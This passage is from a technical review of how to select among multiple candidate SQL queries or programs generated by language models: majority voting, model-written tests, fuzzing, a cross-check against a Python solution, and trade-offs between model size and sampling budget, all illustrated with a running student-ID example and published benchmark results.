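In the student example, rewriting and voting would correct different mistakes. If the model had written only query 4, the error message would have identified the misspelled column. If it had written only query 5, the system would have returned the wrong count because it looked like a normal result, whereas a vote would have discarded it. Lin and colleagues did not combine selection with rewriting, so their results do not show how much using both would improve on using one.

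Rewriting after an empty result can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and a benchmark may not reveal this risk. If nearly every benchmark question has a non-empty answer, an empty result is a reliable sign of a mistake. But a user who asks which invoices are overdue may have none, and a rewrite could loosen the conditions until some rows appear.

Better prompts could achieve more than a perfect choice among queries from a plain prompt. Lin and colleagues combined rewriting with similar worked examples, a draft query that helped narrow down the schema and, for every model except DeepSeek, step-by-step reasoning. With one final query per question, this reached 58.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 61.2% for DeepSeek, 67.1% for Gemini and 69.4% for GPT-5.4. Each model scored higher this way than it would have with a perfect choice among its five plain queries, and the cost was lower than for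 generating those five. Better prompts would presumably also raise the best score possible from a pool of queries, but that would mean paying for the better prompt five times.

### Tests written by a model

Voting on one database cannot separate query 1 from query 2, because both return the same rows. A test, which consists of an input and the expected output, could separate them. For a query, the input can be a small database.

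*CodeT* (2022) introduced a selection method in which a language model writes both the programs and the tests. The method runs every program on every test, groups programs that pass the same tests, and favors groups that pass many tests and contain many programs. Because the model's tests can be wrong, a program does not have to pass all of them to be selected.

Suppose the model writes four tests for the request to list the ids. Three expect student numbers, including one that uses a database with a student who has no name recorded, and the fourth expects admission numbers. Query 1 passes three tests, query 2 passes two, query 3 passes one, and queries 4 and 5 pass none. The software returns query 1, this time choosing it over query 2 without relying on probability. Queries 4 and 5 are grouped together, even though one crashes and the other counts students, because the software records only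 passes and failures.

The tests can take far more computation than the vote. In a comparison from *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), the software asked the model for tests 100 times per HumanEval+ problem and collected up to 500 tests. The limits were 20 requests and 100 tests for longer problems, where tests take more computation to write.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code*, use a simpler rule and analyse when it works. The model writes tests for each candidate program, the software pools all the tests, and the program that passes the most wins. Two rates determine whether this succeeds:

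- **α** is the chance that a test has the wrong expected output, so that a correct program fails it.
- **δ** is the chance that a test is right and also exposes a given wrong program. If there are several wrong programs, δ refers to the one that is hardest to expose.

If δ is larger than α, the tests are independent, and at least one of the N programs is correct, then the chance of choosing a wrong program after K tests is at most

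(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

For 16 programs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, this bound guarantees an error rate below 5% only after about 285 tests. The experiments used one test per program, and with 16 programs and 16 tests, the bound falls below 100% only when δ exceeds α by more than 0.58. The bound therefore shows which properties a test needs but does not predict the measured results.

To improve both rates, Xu and colleagues trained a model in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it for writing tests that the reference solution passed. In the second, each test also had to make a particular wrong program fail. They trained the model to write programs at the same time. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter model on two collections of competition problems, TACO and LiveCodeBench. The selectors chose from 16 programs on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench. A reward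 model is a separate model that scores each answer.

| Choice of program | TACO, before training | TACO, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 14.4 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| Highest reward-model score | 24.9 | 31.1 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| Most generated tests passed | 18.7 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 48.8 |

Before training, the model's own tests helped on both benchmarks, but on TACO they were much less useful than the reward model. After training, they were better on both. A model that can write programs may not write tests good enough for choosing among those programs.

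Generated tests still added little when public tests were available. On LiveCodeBench, filtering the untrained model's programs with the public tests supplied with each problem reached 46.0%, and adding the generated tests raised the score to just 46.2%. The model guessed the expected outputs in its generated tests, whereas somebody had checked those in the public tests.

The guesses also reflect how the model interprets the request. In the student example, a user who wants admission numbers would find three of the four tests wrong, so α is 0.75. Only one test favors query 3 over query 1, so δ is at most 0.25. With more tests in the same proportions, the software would assign more confidence to the wrong choice.

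### Inputs found by fuzzing

Instead of asking a model for expected outputs, the software can look for inputs on which the candidates disagree. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, do this with a fuzzer, a program that makes many small changes to its inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Their system, DiffCodeGen, works on Python programs in four steps:

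1. It fuzzes one of the candidates for a minute and collects the inputs.
2. It runs all the candidates on these inputs.
3. It measures the distance between each pair of programs, which is the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ, and repeatedly merges the closest programs or groups until two clusters remain.
4. From the larger cluster, it returns the program with the smallest total distance to the others.

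The same calculation works for queries if each input is a small database. The table shows what the four working queries from the example return on the real database and on three databases that a fuzzer might produce.

| Database | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real one | 101, 102 | 101, 102 | A-2207, A-2214 | 2 |
| One student with numbers 7 and K-1 | 7 | 7 | K-1 | 1 |
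| One nameless student with 0 for both numbers | 0 | No rows | 0 | 1 |
| Empty table | No rows | No rows | No rows | 0 |

Queries 1 and 2 differ on one database out of four, so their distance is 0.25. The distance is 0.5 between queries 1 and 3, 0.75 between queries 2 and 3, and 1 between query 5 and each of the others. The software first merges queries 1 and 2 and then adds query 3, which leaves query 5 alone in the second cluster. The software returns query 1 because its total distance to the other queries in the larger cluster is the smallest, at 0.75, compared with 1.0 for query 2 and 1.25 for query 3.

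The fuzzed inputs exposed the hidden error without any expected outputs. But the clusters did not separate the two readings of the request. DiffCodeGen always makes two clusters, however many readings a request has, and the outlier query took up the second one.

With 18 programs per problem, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4o-mini's score on LiveCodeBench from 40.9% to 54.4%. Voting based on model-written tests reached 46.6%. The clustering seems to matter little. With GPT-4.1-nano, returning the most central program of the whole pool scored 53.4%, compared with 54.4% for two clusters, a difference of about five problems. Using three to five clusters scored between 53.0% and 53.6%.

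He and colleagues also gave the programs' outputs on the fuzzed inputs to model judges. For programs by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano, every judge came within about two points of clustering. For programs by the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, a judge that scored each program from 1 to 10 reached 50.9%, compared with 46.4% for clustering. That judge was the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, so some of the gain may come from using a better model. Scoring used 14 million tokens per evaluation and pairwise comparisons used 100 million, while clustering used none.

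Fuzzing suits programs with simple inputs such as numbers and text. It has more trouble with inputs that must obey many rules, such as a database with links between tables. Programs that use the current time or random numbers are also a problem, because two runs of the same correct code can give different outputs, which can look like a disagreement.

### A second solution in Python

DPC, a system by Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, creates a suitable database with a language model. It compares only two candidates, but checks them against an answer written in another programming language:

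1. The software groups the queries by their results on the real database and takes one query from each of the two largest classes.
2. The model cuts the schema down to the tables and columns that the two queries need.
3. It invents a few rows of data. If both queries return the same result on them, it tries again.
4. It answers the user's question with a Python program that works on the invented rows.
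5. The software returns the query whose result is closer to that of the Python program.

The idea is that models have seen more Python than SQL and have to spell out each step when writing Python, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake they made in SQL. To measure closeness, the software pairs up the rows of the SQL and Python results so that they overlap as much as possible. If P is the share of the query's output that matches, and R is the share of the Python output that the query reproduces, the score is 2PR/(P + R). A query that returns only one of the two rows in the Python output has P = 1 and R = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.67.

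In the student example, one finalist is query 1 or 2 and the other could be query 3. If the software draws query 2, its small error may go unnoticed because query 1, which is in the same class, is left out. The Python program then has to print one of the two numbers, and the column it uses decides the result. Reading the request a second time gives the model no more information about what the user meant.

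Li and colleagues compared selectors on 500 BIRD questions with five candidates each. The figures are percentages.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.0 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| First query that runs | 44.4 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 46.4 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| Judge chooses from a list | 43.6 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| DPC | 47.6 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| Ceiling | 57.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

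DPC did best with all three models, beating voting by 1.2 to 2.2 points, or 6 to 11 questions. For Qwen and GPT-5, most of the improvement over a random choice came from taking the first query that ran. With GPT-5, that rule beat voting by four questions.

With Qwen, DPC kept the right query in 97.0% of cases where the vote was correct and found it in 21.4% of cases where the vote was wrong. These rates fit the overall score only if the second group excludes questions with no correct query in the pool. That group would then have about 56 questions. DPC would have corrected about 12 of them, but got about 7 others wrong that voting had right. The net gain of about 5 questions could be due to chance. Removing the Python program from the system lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, or three questions, so the evidence for the central idea is weak.

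### When the largest class follows the wrong reading

As the earlier calculations showed, voting removes errors that differ between candidates, but it makes a misreading more likely to be chosen when most candidates share it. In the student example, two queries agree and outvote the misspelled query and the count, each of which matches no other candidate. Query 3 loses for the same reason, although nothing is wrong with it.

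The other selectors have the same problem. For the student pool, each returns student numbers unless the model that judges, writes the tests or writes the Python happens to favor the other column. They can detect that query 2 mishandles a student without a name, because that is an error under either reading, but choosing between the columns requires information about the user.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the largest cluster can be wrong if most candidates share a misconception or the request is ambiguous, but argue that their results support the majority assumption for the vast majority of tasks. Their figures for GPT-4.1-nano suggest otherwise. The larger cluster contained at least 60% of the programs on 489 of 511 problems, yet the system solved only about 278, so it returned a wrong program from a cluster with a clear majority on at least 211. Forcing the programs into two clusters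 exaggerates their agreement, and many of the problems were probably too hard, but a large cluster did not guarantee a correct program.

Benchmarks with one reference answer cannot measure how often a selector discards a valid interpretation of a request. If the reference for the student question uses student numbers, the benchmark counts a vote for student numbers as a success, even though some users wanted admission numbers.

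One of DPC's successes illustrates the problem. The request was for descriptions of the products consumed in September 2013. The majority query took the date from the table of transactions, while the other query also required a matching entry in a separate table of months. DPC generated test data in which a customer bought something that September but had no entry in the second table. The Python program used both tables and returned nothing, so DPC chose the other query. That query agreed with the reference, but many people making this request would have wanted the purchase included.

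In 41.7% of the cases where DPC was right and voting was wrong, the error was in the form of the result, such as its columns or rounding. Some of these are real errors, because a question can specify the format. Others may depend on what the reference's author happened to expect.

A selector can improve its benchmark score by predicting the annotators' habits. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two readings each, and the model's more common reading matches the reference for 800 of them. Voting would score about 80%. A judge trained on references from the same annotators might learn some of their preferences and score 85%. But if real users are evenly split between the readings, and nothing in their requests shows which one they mean, both systems would give half of them the wrong answer.

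## Comparisons across model sizes and sampling budgets

A smaller model can gain more points from extra candidates than a larger one and still be less accurate. It can also match the larger model's accuracy but need so many attempts that it costs more. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Gemma 4 in the same way, which makes it possible to distinguish these outcomes. The larger model has 31 billion parameters, and the smaller, E4B, has the equivalent of about four billion. Both could run queries, inspect columns and search stored values before answering, and both were trained with reinforcement learning on BIRD's training questions. The table gives their execution accuracy on the development questions.

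| | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| One query, before reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| One query, after | 68.5% | 73.7% |
| Vote among 16, after | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| Distinct queries per 16 attempts | 6.3 | 3.4 |

Voting corrected a net 35 of the 1,534 answers for the small model and seven for the large one. Even so, the small model's vote among 16 queries scored lower than a single query from the large model before reinforcement learning. The vote probably also took more computation, since 16 attempts with four billion parameters require about twice the arithmetic of one attempt with 31 billion, if the answers are equally long.

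The large model wrote only 3.4 distinct queries per 16 attempts, and some of those may have differed only in wording, so voting had few alternatives to choose from. Going from one attempt to 16 raised pass@k by 16.2 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one. The 6.3-point gain does not fit the large model's other scores, which rise only 3.5 points from a single query (73.7%) to pass@16 (77.2%). Kakkar and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the larger gain may be measured from the average query sampled at a high temperature, which would score lower than the greedy one.

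### Training changes the pool too

Size alone does not determine how much a model gains. Kakkar and colleagues also trained the 31-billion model on worked solutions. They picked out training questions on which all 16 of its attempts had failed, showed it the reference query, and had it write reasoning that led there. They kept the solutions whose final query returned the right result and added the model's own correct solutions to easier questions. The next table shows what each kind of training did, in per cent. (The untrained model scores half a point lower here than in the comparison of sizes, also without explanation.)

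| Training | One query | Vote among 16 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | – | 76.9 |
| Worked solutions | 72.7 | – | 81.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 74.8 | 81.9 |

Reinforcement learning made the model write correct queries more often on questions it could already solve, but did not increase the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Training on worked solutions let the model produce correct queries for another 4% of questions, though some of this gain may reflect BIRD's conventions rather than better SQL. After both stages, voting still added only half a point, although the share of questions with at least one correct candidate was now seven points above the voting accuracy. The newly found correct queries were evidently too rare to win the vote.

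Sheng and Xu (2025), in *CSC-SQL*, measured how reinforcement learning affects the gain from larger votes. These are their results for the Qwen2.5-Coder family on BIRD's development questions:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Vote among 4 | Vote among 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No | 44.7% | 56.2% | 11.5 |
| 3B | Yes | 53.7% | 60.6% | 6.9 |
| 7B | No | 58.3% | 64.5% | 6.1 |
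| 7B | Yes | 63.7% | 66.2% | 2.4 |
| 14B | No | 65.5% | 67.2% | 1.7 |
| 32B | No | 67.0% | 68.7% | 1.7 |

The gains from reinforcement learning and voting partly overlap. For the 7B model, reinforcement learning added 5.4 points with four candidates but only 1.7 with 64. For XiYanSQL, a 7B model from another family, the version without reinforcement learning was slightly ahead once the vote included 64 candidates.

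Training can also increase the gain from sampling when a model starts out too weak. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hardly improved between one attempt and 16. After training on example solutions, pass@k rose by 20% to 30% over the same range for models of every size tested, including 7B. The trained 32B model reached a pass@16 of 63%, while the gains of the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B diminished after four attempts.

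### Equal budgets in 2024

The best-known comparisons at equal budgets used models that are now outdated. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) had four sizes of Code Llama each generate as many programs as the same budget allowed. They measured the budget both in running time and in the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Generating one program with the 70B model took 10.4 times as many FLOPs and 14.2 times as long as with the 7B model. A task counted as solved if any of the programs passed its unit tests.

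The table shows the scores, in per cent, that could be reached with the FLOPs of a single 70B attempt. Where no score was published for the exact number of attempts, the entry gives the range between the scores for the nearest published numbers.

| Model | Attempts | HumanEval | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10 | 48.9–68.7 | 12.1–23.0 | 0.5–1.6 |
| 13B | 5 | 56.2–77.0 | 23.1–36.3 | 2.1–5.3 |
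| 34B | 2 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 1.3 |
| 70B | 1 | 46.7 | 22.6 | 1.7 |

On HumanEval, all three smaller models beat a single attempt by the largest model. On competition problems, the 13B model still beat it, but the 7B model did not, because it wrote correct programs so rarely that ten attempts were too few.

The result reversed when no tests were available to pick the correct program. Hassid and colleagues had each of the four models rank programs written by the 7B model by average log probability. Larger rankers chose better, but for the same running time, having the larger model write one program by greedy decoding consistently worked better. A verifier trained to recognise correct programs did not help. The experiment shows that probabilities are a poor substitute for tests, but it leaves open how well execution voting would work, because none of these selectors ran the code.

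Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended sampling to 10,000 attempts per problem. They found that pass@k, averaged over a benchmark and written here as c, often follows the curve

ln c ≈ a × k^b

with a and b both negative. Once c is close to 1, −ln c is almost the same as the failure rate 1 − c, so the failure rate falls as a power of k. This is the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues later traced to nearly impossible tasks. The fit is looser than for the laws that relate a model's performance to its training, and on one set of formal proofs it was poor.

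On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. The curve exp(−1.84k^−0.21), where k is the number of attempts per issue, passes through DeepSeek's two results and predicts 27% for five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%, at a total cost of $10.80. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51.

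These scores rely on the benchmark's tests to pick out the successful attempt, and a developer facing a new bug may not have such a test. The tests could also give different results for the same code on 11.3% of the issues. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the tests rejected correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. Part of the gain from many attempts therefore comes from eventually producing the output that the tests accept, much as a generated query may succeed by following the same interpretation as the reference query.

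Within a model family, raising pass@k from one level to another took roughly the same multiple of attempts whatever the model's size, so small models improved along a similar curve to large ones but needed more attempts to reach each level. At equal FLOPs, Llama 3 8B beat the 70B version on three maths benchmarks, but the 70B version was almost always better on CodeContests. Gemma-2B's pass@k on CodeContests rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems.

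Voting stopped improving long before pass@k did. On maths problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama 3 8B's pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### A smaller model on an idle machine

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) repeated the comparison with newer open models and measured time and energy directly. Their software chose among Qwen2.5-Coder's programs using tests that a user might have, such as the examples in the problem. If several programs passed, it chose the one with the highest average log probability. They then scored its choice on separate tests. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns compare eight attempts by the 7B model with one by the 32B model.

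| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, eight | 32B, one | 32B, eight | Speed advantage of 7B | Energy advantage of 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6 | 89.4 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 67.1 | 1.3× | 1.3× |

Using tests to choose among eight attempts helped the small model more than the large one on every benchmark. The small model then matched or beat a single attempt by the large model, and took less time. When the large model also had eight attempts, it kept a lead of four to eight points on three of the four benchmarks.

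Eight attempts do not take eight times as long because, at every step, the hardware has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory. When the machine writes only one program, fetching takes most of the time, and a single fetch can serve many programs. If B is the number of programs in progress, then approximately

time per step = (size of weights / memory bandwidth) × max(1, B/B*)

where B* is the point at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For the B200 GPUs in these tests, B* is about 290. If N requests arrive together, the small model should be no slower than the large one as long as its attempts per request do not exceed

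(size of large model / size of small model) × B*/N

The 32B model's weights take up 4.3 times as much memory as the 7B model's, so the formula gives a limit of about 25 attempts for 50 simultaneous requests. The limit based on measured times on MBPP+ is a little above 16, because the formula ignores other overhead.

A smaller model's advantage can disappear on a laptop if it needs many attempts. On two Apple machines, the 7B model needed two to four attempts to match a 14B model, and was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast. The 3B model needed 16 attempts to match the 14B model on LiveCodeBench. Those attempts took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as one attempt by the 14B model and used more energy. On a shared server, extra attempts also compete with other users' requests. People who pay by the token pay the same price for extra attempts even when they run on otherwise idle hardware.

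A compressed 7B model that wrote its own tests and made eight attempts scored only 1.1 to 3.9 points below a single attempt by the 32B model. With fifty attempts, it scored 3.2 points lower than the 32B model on BigCodeBench and 0.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Galanti and colleagues also had the 32B model write the tests on two benchmarks, which changed accuracy by only about a point. The generated tests were weak because correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on them.

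Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, had models of the same two sizes, 7B and 32B, complete existing code. They chose among the 7B model's six or seven attempts by log probability alone. The 7B model did better in Python and about as well in C#, while taking no more time than the 32B model took for one attempt and using one GPU instead of four. This seems to contradict the findings of Hassid's group, but the score measured how closely the text resembled the original code, so a completion with one misspelled name would score almost full marks and still fail to run.

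### Why stronger models usually gain less

Since a very large vote returns the model's most common answer, it raises the score on a task from p, the share of correct attempts, to 1 if that answer is correct, and lowers it to 0 if not. Here are three invented models:

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the correct answer is the most common | 20%, with p = 0.6 | 60%, with p = 0.75 | 75%, with p = 0.98 |
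| Tasks where a wrong answer is more common | 30%, with p = 0.1 | 20%, with p = 0.2 | 5%, with p = 0.3 |
| Tasks the model never solves | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Score with one attempt | 15% | 49% | 75% |
| Score with a very large vote | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Ceiling with unlimited attempts | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The middle model gains the most from voting but stays 15 points behind the strong one. With a perfect selector, it would match the strong model. The strong model gains nothing from voting because it rarely makes mistakes on tasks it can solve, and most or all of its answers to the remaining tasks are wrong, including some where it interprets the request differently from the benchmark.

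Real models show the same division. During reinforcement learning on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, Kakkar and colleagues looked for training questions on which some of the model's 16 attempts were right and others wrong. Typically, only 1 to 15 of 192 questions met this condition. On each of the rest, the attempts were either all right or all wrong.

In a nearly controlled test of the role of small errors, Galanti and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 with a version that stores each weight in about one bit instead of 16, which makes the model less reliable without changing its number of parameters or design. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 to 8.3 points on four benchmarks, but pass@50 changed by no more than 1.5 points. Two to four attempts were enough to recover the lost accuracy.

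On three of the benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 7.7 to 16.3 points from the 3B to the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, while pass@50 varied by at most 2.4 points across the four sizes. On LiveCodeBench, however, pass@50 rose from 30.3% for the 3B model to 42.9% for the 32B. In a separate run with 500 attempts per problem, the 7B model still wrote no correct program for 57% of the LiveCodeBench problems. On easy benchmarks, a larger model helps mostly by making fewer small errors, but on hard ones it also solves problems that the smaller model cannot.

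A model can produce more uniform programs and still cover at least as many readings of an ambiguous request. In the tests of SchemaBeam, ordinary sampling covered both readings of an ambiguous column question more often with the largest of the three models than with the smallest.

### Gains that do not follow capability

If the explanation is right, a strong model should gain a lot wherever it makes many slips, and a very weak model should gain little. *Query and Conquer* (Borchmann and Wydmuch, 2025) provides a good test. Borchmann and Wydmuch asked models for ordinary SQL and for PipeSQL, an unfamiliar dialect that the prompt had to explain. From ten candidate queries, they chose the one whose results were most similar to those of the others. The figures are percentage accuracy on BIRD questions.

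| Model | SQL, greedy | SQL, chosen from ten | PipeSQL, greedy | PipeSQL, chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 43.6 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7 | 56.6 | 31.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 56.5 | 37.4 | 54.0 |

In ordinary SQL, the 8B model gained nearly 11 points and the larger ones less than three. In PipeSQL, the 8B model gained about three points and the larger ones 17 to 20. The larger models could evidently work out the queries but often got the new syntax wrong, and comparing results removed those failures. The 8B model produced too few correct queries for the comparison to help much.

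Other results show that accuracy with one attempt is a poor guide to the ceiling, the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts is correct. With greedy decoding, GPT-4o answered 51.6% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 44.1%. With ten attempts each, GPT-4o produced at least one correct query for 62.2% of questions and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 67.9%. GPT-4o's ceiling was also practically the same as GPT-4o mini's. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o repeated the same answers, including some that followed a different convention from BIRD's.

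Models with similar starting accuracy can also gain different amounts from additional samples. In Sheng and Xu's tests, three models scored between 65.5% and 65.9% when voting among four queries. Increasing this to 64 queries added 1.7 points for both OmniSQL-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. OmniSQL-7B was as accurate as models two to ten times its size and gained as little as the 32B Qwen model, which again suggests that training is part of the explanation.

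Voting can still help models trained with reinforcement learning. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from Databricks whose score on BIRD's test questions rose from 73.6% to 75.7% with a weighted vote among seven answers. That is more than four times the gain of the similar-sized Gemma, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, voting rules and numbers of candidates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that such results are hard to compare unless studies report the full procedure and the computation used.

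Voting over more candidates can make smaller models' results worse. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) found that GPT-4o kept improving up to 21 candidates, while GPT-4o mini peaked at 7 to 15. This could happen if the weaker model's most common answer is wrong on more questions. However, Borchmann and Wydmuch saw no such decline for GPT-4o mini with up to 30 candidates, so the decline in *OpenSearch-SQL* may be due to the prompt or to chance.

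Models that reason at length before answering are also an exception to the simple pattern. Galanti and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same architecture, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. On LiveCodeBench, 50 attempts raised the direct version from 43.8% to 52.6% and the reasoning version from 51.7% to 64.6%, so the stronger version gained more. With perfect selection among the attempts, their scores would have differed by only about three points. The main difference was that the visible tests picked out the reasoning version's correct programs much more reliably.

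### What equal accuracy costs

Whether a small model is cheaper depends on the alternative. In Borchmann and Wydmuch's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 54.8% on BIRD with 30 queries per question, just ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 53.9%. They estimate that the small model can match o1 for about a thirtieth of the cost. But the 32B model of the same family scored 55.0% with one greedy query. Generating 30 queries with the 7B model takes more than six times as much arithmetic, so the saving came largely from avoiding o1.

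Better selection narrows the difference between model sizes. Sheng and Xu send the queries from the two largest behaviour classes to a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, which writes eight revised queries for a second vote. With 64 initial queries, this brought the 7B Qwen to 68.7%, equal to a plain vote among 64 queries by the 32B version. If computation is roughly estimated as parameters times queries, the 7B system used about as much as a plain vote among 16 queries by the 32B model, which scored almost the same (68.5%) without needing a specially trained reviser.

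The same budget can be used for longer reasoning instead of more attempts. Galanti and colleagues compared eight programs from the direct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with one from the reasoning version, and timed both on a fixed batch of 40 prompts.

| Benchmark | Eight direct attempts | Time | One attempt with reasoning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 79.3% | 53 s | 79.5% | 124 s |
| HumanEval+ | 89.9% | 137 s | 91.2% | 84 s |
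| LiveCodeBench | 53.0% | 199 s | 51.7% | 186 s |

The direct attempts were much faster on MBPP+, the single reasoned attempt was faster and more accurate on HumanEval+, and the two approaches performed similarly on LiveCodeBench.

Feedback can be a better use of the budget than either. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, comparing independent attempts with a loop that used feedback to revise one program, given the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. Each task is worth almost seven points, so only large differences mean much, such as the loop's lead with 5,000 tokens. That lead agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for rewriting queries.
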